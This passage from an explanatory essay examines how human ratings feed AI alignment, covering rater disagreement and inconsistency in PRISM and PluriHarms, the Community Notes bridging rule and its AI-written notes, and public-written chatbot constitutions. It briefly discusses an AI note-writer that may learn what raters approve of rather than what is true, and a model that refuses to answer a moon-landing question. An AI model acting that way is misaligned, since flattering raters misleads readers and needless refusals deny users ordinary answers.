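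On this quality a second measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one expert scored high, the others scored low, but a difference in overall strictness alone can produce a negative value. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never disagreed about which of two replies was better. Expert C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A scored as 4, only slightly more than the 92% of all replies to which C gave a 2.

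If a developer only needs to know which of two replies is better, subtracting each expert's average score removes differences in strictness. But this doesn't settle whether a chatbot must announce that it is an AI, which A and C disagreed about, and neither would a larger panel. By the formula used above for DICES, averaging about 32 such psychiatrists would raise the reliability of this score to 0.75, which counts as excellent. The score would still be an average of incompatible standards, and it would shift if the developer recruited more people like A or more like C.

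The study is good evidence that training and professional commitment do not guarantee agreement. It provides much less evidence about motive, because the researchers did not vary the psychiatrists' pay, their reasons for taking part or the consequences of careless work. Each psychiatrist gave 2,880 scores, and fatigue may have led to shortcuts. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that they often made one overall judgement of risk and entered it twice.

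The interviews can't rule this out, since people may construct a tidy philosophy afterwards to explain their scores. The paper is also inconsistent about some of the evidence for Expert C's philosophy. It describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but treats C's high scores on the two harm scales as a sign that C saw more danger than the others. If 5 was the best score, C saw less danger than they did.

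Jafari and colleagues add that the psychiatrists' ratings partly reflect their views on whether AI should offer mental-health support. A psychiatrist who thinks it should not might score strictly out of honest clinical judgement or to help keep such products off the market, and the scores would look the same. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so it is unknown how consistently they would have rated the same reply.

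## PRISM and PluriHarms: asking the same rater again

Suppose a rater gives a chatbot's reply 80 points out of 100, sees the same reply an hour later and gives it 30. The developer can't tell which score to use, and the rater may have no real opinion of the reply. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether raters' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They searched two collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, for scores that changed.

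### Answers without opinions

Since the 1960s, survey researchers have studied non-attitudes, the answers people give when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when researchers asked people the same political questions again, their answers on some issues matched the earlier ones so poorly that many seemed to have replied at random. People give such answers to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant, and a survey's results can change a lot when it offers "don't know" as an option.

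Other people form a view only when asked, from whatever comes to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. It can depend on wording, as when people choose differently if a 10% death rate is described as a 90% survival rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types:

| Type | What happens | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
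| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and it changes with wording or context | Ask a better question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The score comes from confusion, inattention or a badly designed task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, even if it is not fully settled | Train on it |

Non-attitudes could limit the quality of safety judgements even if raters are well motivated and the aggregation rule is sound. Higher pay doesn't give a careful rater an opinion, and no rule can recover an opinion that never existed. Suppose 60% of raters have a view of a reply, and 30% of those find it harmful. If the other raters answer at random, the share of "harmful" votes is

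0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%,

and the majority verdict is still right. But if an alarming word in the question leads 90% of the raters without a view to say "harmful", the share rises to 54% and the verdict reverses. Adding raters would only measure the 54% more precisely.

### Two collections of ratings

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models, often about their own values or a controversial subject. Each person wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four models and scored each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The website recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at each turn for the person to score.

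For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) paid 100 people in the United States $15 an hour to score 150 requests to a chatbot. The raters had to imagine that the chatbot answered each request helpfully and say how harmful that would be, from 0 to 100. A language model had written the requests in graded series, each running from an innocent question about a subject to a plainly dangerous one, and the researchers chose mostly borderline requests from these.

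Neither project was designed to retest raters, so Ghafouri and colleagues found near-repeats with a program that measures similarity of meaning. They called a rater inconsistent on a pair if the two scores differed by 15 points or more, which happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

A gap of 15 points is not very large for this kind of scoring. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored texts twice for how subjective they were. Some scores changed, mostly by up to 25 points, even on texts where the annotators' first scores had been within 3 points of each other.

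### One greeting, three scores

One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to think of a preference that would explain all three. But only 44 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs had exactly the same message, reply and model. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves classified those 44 as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artefacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference.

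One example they give of a constructed preference is a rater's scoring of a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The same rater scored it 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. In one of the artefacts, the chatbot had repeated the user's message, and the rater scored that reply 47 and 1.

The classification is partly circular. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so unsurprisingly all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries were classified as non-attitudes. The other seven non-attitudes were about factual answers. None of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks was a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues say that these problems are common for the value judgements that matter most in AI alignment, but their clearest cases of missing opinions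 are about small talk. People who have no opinion about a chatbot's greeting may still have firm views on safety questions, such as whether it should help a stalker.

Some of the repeated ratings may not have been made on separate occasions either. One rater gave 100 and 50 to identical replies to a thank-you message. People usually thank a chatbot after it has answered something, and at that point in a conversation PRISM showed two replies from one model together. The rater may have seen the same reply twice on one screen and moved only one slider. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, the score an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle.

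Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, although the overall rate was only 19.9%. This can happen if a few raters supply most of the pairs. For example, if two raters each contradict themselves on one of two pairs, and a third does so on 2 of 16, the median rate is 50% but the overall rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%.

The PRISM median of 56.4% more likely comes from a wider search than from the 683 pairs. An appendix describes such a search, which found 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The same appendix says an earlier draft reported that 26.55% of PRISM raters had at least one inconsistent pair. If that figure refers to the 683 pairs, most raters had none and the median would be zero. The PluriHarms median of 36.7% also fits a wider search. It equals 11 pairs out of 30, and a looser similarity threshold gives exactly 30 pairs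 per rater, compared with at most seven in the main analysis.

The wider PRISM search seems to have matched users' messages without requiring the replies to match. With up to four answers to each of 8,011 opening messages, PRISM contains up to

8,011 × 6 = 48,066

pairs of different answers to the same opening message. A rater who gives a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 is doing the job properly. The 56.4% is therefore poor evidence that the typical rater contradicts themselves more than half the time.

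### The same request in different words

PluriHarms raters never saw the same request twice, so the comparison there uses seven pairs of similar requests. The researchers judged three pairs equivalent. In the other four, they considered one request more harmful, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail.

The 35.7% figure counts any gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent, even in the four of the seven pairs where the scores should differ. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater agreed with the researchers about which request was worse and gave it a clearly higher score. (The paper defines this category in two ways, but only one fits its totals.) A stricter count includes only gaps of more than 30 points on equivalent requests and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction. By that count, 78 of the 673 cases (11.6%) were inconsistent.

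The best evidence in the paper comes from the equivalent pairs, in which the same rater scored two versions of one request. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the two scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of both requests | Mean score, first wording | Mean score, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in commercial software | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
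| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

On the software requests, many raters changed their scores a great deal, but the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out, so the average moved by only one point. A developer can largely ignore that kind of inconsistency by averaging enough raters. On the reactor requests, the average fell by 15 points, which is a shared error.

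One rater gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues class this as a constructed preference, but a lack of knowledge could also explain it. The two versions use different technical terms, and someone who doesn't know how a reactor works may recognise the danger in only one of them. That rater could still have a stable view that nobody should help to sabotage a reactor. If so, explaining the terms or using a rater with the right training would solve the problem.

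### What repeated questions show

Planned repeats give better evidence. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changed the order of the details, and discarded any session in which a person failed an attention check.

In the larger of the two studies, the 82 participants made their own most frequent choice about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial cases. Someone who tossed a coin at each of 20 repetitions would score about 59%, so most people had a real leaning even on the controversial cases. Participants changed their minds more often on choices they found difficult.

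Raters can also be consistent over time and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, then later rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. Their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, but agreement between raters was low for overall similarity and for meaning. Unstable opinions therefore can't explain much of the disagreement in that study.

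The PluriHarms ratings show signs that raters hold stable views. Li and colleagues gave a language model 100 of one person's scores and asked it to predict that person's other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's average scores instead. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning how strict the person is, but strictness that carries over from one request to the next is also a stable trait.

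In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when their choices are swapped. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained why. On a fifth of the items, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. The raters may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. The result doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary, and in normal RLHF the developer records the original choice.

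### Removing the less consistent raters

To find out whether inconsistency affects safety verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and gave each rater a score for each theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random group of that rater's scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of real preferences. Raters with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, were also stricter, scoring requests 13.2 points higher on average than the others. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two groups, and not by the 13 points that Ghafouri and colleagues describe as the effect of filtering.

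They then simulated panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. According to the main text, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. The appendix lists reversals on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the figure in the main text may be the sum of the two.

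Removing half the raters at random would also reverse some verdicts. If the share of raters who call a request harmful were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the 150 requests, removing a random half would reverse about six verdicts. PluriHarms has many borderline requests, so the true number could be higher.

Strict raters may also look consistent because the top of the scale limits how much their scores can vary. The ratio controls for the simplest version of this problem. If a rater scores everything between 85 and 100, the variance is small both within a theme and in a random group, so the ratio stays near 1.

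The control fails if the upper limit of the scale compresses scores more in some themes than in others. Suppose a lenient rater scores the three requests in each of two serious themes at 60, 80 and 100, and those in a mild theme at 10, 30 and 50. A strict rater makes the same judgements but adds 30 points to each score, up to the limit of 100. The lenient rater's average ratio is 0.43 and the strict rater's is 0.34, although both are consistent. With one serious theme and one mild one, the two raters' ratios are nearly equal, so the effect depends on the mix of themes. Repeating the analysis on requests that almost nobody scores near 100 would show how much the effect matters in PluriHarms.

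The graded requests create a more basic problem. A careful rater might give 5 to a question about how locks work and 95 to a request for help with a burglary. If both fall under the same theme, the high variance makes that rater look inconsistent. A rater who gives 80 to anything about locks looks consistent and is also stricter on average. The link between consistency and strictness could therefore come partly from raters who judge the subject and pay little attention to the request. Filtering by this ratio could remove some of the most careful raters.

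A developer would probably gain more from rewriting the questions on unstable themes than from filtering out unstable raters. In a statistical model of the ratios, age, politics, education and other measured traits predicted almost nothing. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance, and differences between raters for only about a ninth.

Once the ratings are collected, however, the developer can only drop answers or change their weight, and both are part of the aggregation rule. The developer has to choose a measure of consistency and a cut-off, and in PluriHarms that choice makes the verdicts stricter. Whether it is justified depends on the raters' role. If they are applying a company's policy, a rater who contradicts themselves has made at least one mistake. If they are acting as a small legislature, discarding their votes is much harder to justify, because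 voters don't lose the right to vote when they change their minds.

### Inattention, better models and cost

The simplest objection is that inconsistent raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks. Li and colleagues removed 8 of their 108 raters for failing an attention check, and the rest rated plainly harmful requests 92 on average and plainly harmless ones 7. But someone can pass three checks and still misread a few of 150 requests, especially when spending less than half a minute on each.

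The easy pair about bank executives gives a rough idea of how often this happened. Hardly anyone should find either version harmful, yet 5% of the raters scored the two more than 30 points apart. If such slips were equally common on the other two equivalent pairs, they would explain about a fifth of the large gaps there. They could explain more, because a technical request is easier to misread.

Another objection is that a richer statistical model could account for the inconsistency. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's reliability as Dawid-Skene does, and gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. Its measure of agreement is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0 for an even split and only 0.03 for a vote of three to two among equally reliable raters. A formula converts this measure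 into a training weight of at least one half.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models can be extended, but argue that the four types of answer need different treatment. For example, improving the model can't show a developer that a question was confusing, or fix its wording. This is a good reason to test questions before collecting thousands of answers. The argument is less convincing once the answers are in, because their own proposals include weighting each rater's contribution by a reliability score, much as a noise model would.

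Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent rater can still be wrong. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "polite" will pass every retest. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make the same point about agreement between raters, who may all misread the instructions in the same way.

Retesting raters can be cheap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five raters each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The researchers recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater. If a rater is consistent 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a typical error of 9 percentage points, which is small enough to spot someone answering at random but too large to rank ordinary raters. Repeating that many items is also impractical for volunteer projects like OpenAssistant, where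 many people complete only a few tasks. Offering an "unsure" button costs even less than retesting, and it lets people without an opinion say so.

The strongest reason for doubt is that nobody has shown that removing raters who contradict themselves improves a trained model, which Ghafouri and colleagues call an open question. Huang and colleagues trained better models by weighting raters, but they measured whether raters agreed with one another, not with their own earlier answers. A rater with minority views could therefore give the same answers on every retest and still be given less weight.

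Wu's experiments suggest that the answer will depend on which comparisons raters judge inconsistently. Reversing a random 10% of preference labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing 16% of labels for one reward model and 33% for another of a different size halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. But reversing the closest 30% of comparisons nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Raters probably also change their minds most on close comparisons, as the kidney choices suggest.

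A fair test of filtering would be to train one model without the least consistent raters' ratings and another without the ratings of the same number of raters chosen at random. New raters could then compare the two models' answers, particularly on borderline requests.

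## Community Notes and public constitutions: rules that require agreement across groups

Raters can hold firm, stable views and still use their votes to help their own side. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, has many such raters. Volunteers write short notes that correct or explain other people's posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Researchers call this a bridging rule. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the rule, cites research showing that contributors tend to rate notes written from the opposing political side.

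### How the rule works

Twitter (now X) launched the programme as Birdwatch in January 2021. At first, a note needed "helpful" votes from at least 84% of its raters. Outside researchers warned that a coordinated group could abuse this rule by voting in large numbers to publish whatever notes it liked.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, replaced it with a formula that predicts every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

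predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint.

The program uses only the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics. It searches for the numbers that best reproduce those ratings, so people who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint numbers. If a rater and a note lean the same way, the last term is positive and the formula predicts a favourable vote. The note's helpfulness is the support that shared viewpoint and leniency don't explain. A note appears if its helpfulness reaches 0.40. At −0.08 or below it counts as unhelpful, and in between it needs more ratings.

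In an invented example, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. The overall mean is 0.2, and everyone's leniency is zero. A hundred people rate each of two notes.

| | Partisan note | Shared note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" votes from the left | 90 of 90 | 37 of 50 |
| "Helpful" votes from the right | 1 of 10 | 37 of 50 |
| Total share of "helpful" votes | 91% | 74% |
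| Note's viewpoint | −0.45 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Old rule (84% of votes) | appears | does not appear |
| Bridging rule (helpfulness of 0.40) | does not appear | appears |

For the partisan note, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.1 for raters on the right, which matches how they voted. Dawid-Skene would probably have produced the same verdict as the 90 raters.

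If only one side has rated a note, the votes can't separate helpfulness from a shared viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues handle this with penalties. The program minimises the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times the squares of the mean, leniency and helpfulness terms, and only 0.03 times the squares of the viewpoints. Explaining votes by viewpoint is therefore five times cheaper. Suppose 95% of left-leaning raters like a note and nobody on the right has rated it. The formula has to explain 0.75 above the overall mean, and it assigns about 0.61 to viewpoint and 0.12 to helpfulness. More votes from the left won't get the note published. (In the table, the penalties would lower the two helpfulness scores to about 0.27 and 0.47, with the same outcome.)

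The program then removes unreliable raters and repeats the calculation. In the 2022 version, at least 66% of a person's early ratings had to match the notes' provisional labels. This test and a similar one for note writers removed about half of the raters. The filter makes sabotage harder, but it also gives raters a reason to guess the consensus, and it can exclude a careful person who often dissents.

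### Are the notes accurate, and do they work?

In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users misleading posts with or without a note. Notes chosen by the old 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the post's claim, and notes chosen by the bridging formula made them 41% less likely. Democrats rated the formula's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by the simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful.

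The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers used that survey to pick the best of several formulas. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. That survey also included notes that scored too low for publication, which may partly explain the smaller reduction. In a separate experiment on the live site, people who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share it.

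*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, summarises later research by outsiders. One study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate. Another found that reposts dropped by 46% after a note appeared.

The second figure covers only what happens after the note appears. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that notes that got a verdict waited a median of about six hours for it. If a post has by then had three quarters of the reposts it would get without a note, cutting the rest by 46% reduces the total by only about 12%. According to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticism of such delays led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method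 in November 2025.

### The notes that never appear

DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% of notes have no verdict and are waiting for more ratings, a share that has hardly changed in three years. The programme has grown from about 49 notes a day in the pilot's first 45 weeks to about 2,000 a day between September 2025 and March 2026, as implied by R Street Institute's totals.

There are two reasons why a note can get stuck: too few people rated it, or enough people rated it but the two sides didn't agree. Miller and colleagues say that a note effectively needs ten ratings to appear, and that 54% of the waiting notes have fewer. Combining this with DiResta's figure gives a rough breakdown of all notes:

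- 12% got a verdict, favourable or not.
- 48% had fewer than ten ratings.
- 40% had at least ten ratings but no agreement.

Ten is a minimum, so some of the 40% would probably get a verdict if more people rated them, but recruiting raters would help only some of the notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The state's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claims. Both people and AI programs wrote notes about them, but none of the notes passed.

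The failures matter most during elections. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news, found that the programme left 93.1% of false claims about the 2026 US midterms unflagged, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Meta has copied the idea, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

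The bridging rule stops a partisan majority from publishing a note by outvoting everyone else, and the notes that do appear are mostly accurate and persuade people in both parties. However, the rule did not bring in more raters, and it made the requirement for them stricter because a note now needs raters from both sides.

### What a hostile group can still do

A hostile group can promote a model on Chatbot Arena just by voting for it often enough, but to promote a note on Community Notes it also has to win votes from the other side or imitate people on that side. In the example above, with the penalties included, six more "helpful" votes from accounts with right-leaning records would publish the partisan note, but only because so few real people on the right had rated it. The accounts would first have to build up those records, and they could pass the 66% test by voting honestly on about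 two notes out of three.

Partisan raters can block a note without disguising their viewpoint. If 14 more right-leaning raters called the shared note unhelpful, its score would fall just below 0.40. These numbers hold only if the votes don't change the program's estimates of anyone's viewpoint. A partisan group can therefore suppress a correction more easily than it can publish a false one, at least if both sides have rated the notes. Real attempts do happen. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the publication's report on what it calls a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes.

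### Notes written by AI

X has let AI programs write notes since September 2025, while people still rate them. By June 2026 the company's own program, the Community Writer, was writing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared. DiResta reports that in September the Community Writer's six accounts wrote 55% of the notes that appeared, and points out that X had set up Community Notes so that users, not the company, would decide what counts as misinformation. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer has the same access as any outside program, and users' ratings still determine which notes appear.

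AI-written notes save raters' time. The R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for each AI-written note that appeared and 908 for each human-written one. It found that 88.8% of the AI-written notes with a verdict were successful, compared with 68.5% of the human-written ones. It suggests that directing raters to the most successful writers could nearly double the number of corrections that appear. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the two sides disagree on many of the notes left without a verdict.

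Miller and colleagues say AI notes add to human ones, but their figures leave some doubt. They report that the number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. If X's accounts wrote 55% of the new total, everyone else's notes made up 0.45 × 1.86 = 0.84 of the old total, so people's own notes fell by at least 16%. Volunteers may have lost interest, or they may have seen that a program had already written a suitable note. The Community Writer was first to propose a note on 60% of the posts where it competed with other writers.

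X also trained one of the models behind the Community Writer on data from the programme, and uses a second model that predicts raters' verdicts to pick the best of several drafts. This is close to RLHF and carries the same risk, that the writer learns what raters approve of instead of what is true. Raters praised AI notes for their sources and neutral tone, but a model can learn a neutral tone without getting the facts right. The study that found 97% accuracy covered notes written before AI writers joined, so it provides little evidence about this risk.

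### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used a similar rule to let members of the public write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model compares answers using a written list of principles, so the developer needs fewer human ratings.

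The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, balancing the sample by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the company did not track. They screened out anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given poor data in a pilot.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Each person had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and proposals that training couldn't carry out, such as reporting crimes.

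Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by

group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree.

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. The groups had 708 and 386 members, which adds up to more than the 1,002 participants, and the paper doesn't explain why.

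A statement with 98% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller has 88% support overall but scores 0.69, so it fails. One with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. The two groups count equally, and any statement with less than 72.3% support in either group fails.

The cut-off is stricter when there are more groups. With two groups, a statement needs about 85% support in each on average, but with five it would need about 94%. The number of groups the software finds therefore affects which principles enter the constitution.

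### Testing the public's chatbot

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it tended to describe good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
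|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, by human comparison | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, by human comparison | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a particularly large drop for disability. According to the paper's text, the model with Anthropic's constitution led by 22 points in harmlessness, but the paper's table labels the same row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result. Either way the gap is small, because a 22-point lead on the scale that Chatbot Arena uses means winning about 53% of comparisons.

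Some differences in the models' behaviour fit their principles. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Paid raters from another platform compared the models, so the results don't show whether the original participants would have thought the chatbot reflected their principles.

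### OpenAI asks about particular answers

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked the public about specific answers instead of general principles. It recruited about 1,000 people who could read English from 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 invented requests on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

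A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the gaps into proposed changes, some written by a researcher and others by a language model. Its staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. The staff also considered risks that participants could not judge from single answers, such as mass political manipulation. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated the public as a source of evidence, while Anthropic's experiment gave the public some of the authority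 of a legislature, within limits the researchers set.

OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It did not use a bridging rule or go back to ask participants whether the proposed wording matched what they had meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, preserves more of the disagreement. It includes two versions of the participants' criteria for a good answer. The full version has about 15 criteria for each request, including contradictory ones. The core version keeps at most four compatible criteria with high average ratings. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to include Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary, and the core version leaves out both criteria.

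Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant views. In their tests, the core version matched the crowd's combined ranking of answers on 76% of comparisons, and the full version matched it on 75%. The core version could still have lost minority views despite the similar scores, because the combined ranking is itself an average in which those views hardly count.

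### Bland principles and lone warnings

One objection to bridging rules is that they favour statements nobody would dispute. Participants in Anthropic's experiment mostly agreed with each other, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that Americans broadly agree on how chatbots should behave. But it is easy to agree that "AI should be respectful", and people who do may still disagree about whether a chatbot that refuses to discuss painkillers is being respectful. Disagreements were easier to see among OpenAI's participants, who judged specific answers.

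*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, criticizes the collective process as a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues chose their formula to prevent this. It protects any minority large enough to form its own group, but not a smaller minority or one spread across both groups.

The most serious case is a minority that is right about a harm. Suppose someone proposes that a chatbot should warn people with liver disease about painkillers. In each group, 27% agree, 3% disagree and 70% pass because they don't know. Nine out of ten people with an opinion support the warning, but it scores 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.07 and fails. Polis sensibly lets people pass when they have no opinion, but the formula counts those passes against the statement. Counting only "agree" and "disagree" votes would raise the score to 0.81, but a few enthusiasts could then get a statement approved that everyone else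 had skipped.

Bridging rules can't correct mistakes that both sides share, either. The Community Notes formula removes the effect of only the one division of opinion that best explains the votes. If the left and the right both believe the same wrong dose is correct, a note that repeats it will look helpful.

The designers accept some of these drawbacks. Wojcik and colleagues say they would rather miss good notes than publish bad ones, because bad notes could damage the community and Twitter's reputation. Huang and colleagues mention that a developer could keep every statement and weight the better-supported ones more heavily in training, which would give a lone warning a little influence instead of none. OpenAI says no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests it could eventually offer several.

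Wojcik and colleagues' reply is more convincing for notes than for safety rules. A post without a note stays as it was, and readers can still find a correction elsewhere, but a chatbot that lacks a safety rule may give dangerous advice to people who have no reason to doubt it.

When the groups fail to agree, the developer's default decides whether the chatbot may give a reply. In the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the chatbot's reply unsafe. Multiplying the two shares gives "unsafe" a score of 0.25. Even if everyone else had called the reply safe, "safe" would score only 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.19. Neither score is close to 0.723, so the default applies. A developer could require agreement across groups before it relaxes a safety rule, and send a reply to experts for review if any one group objects.
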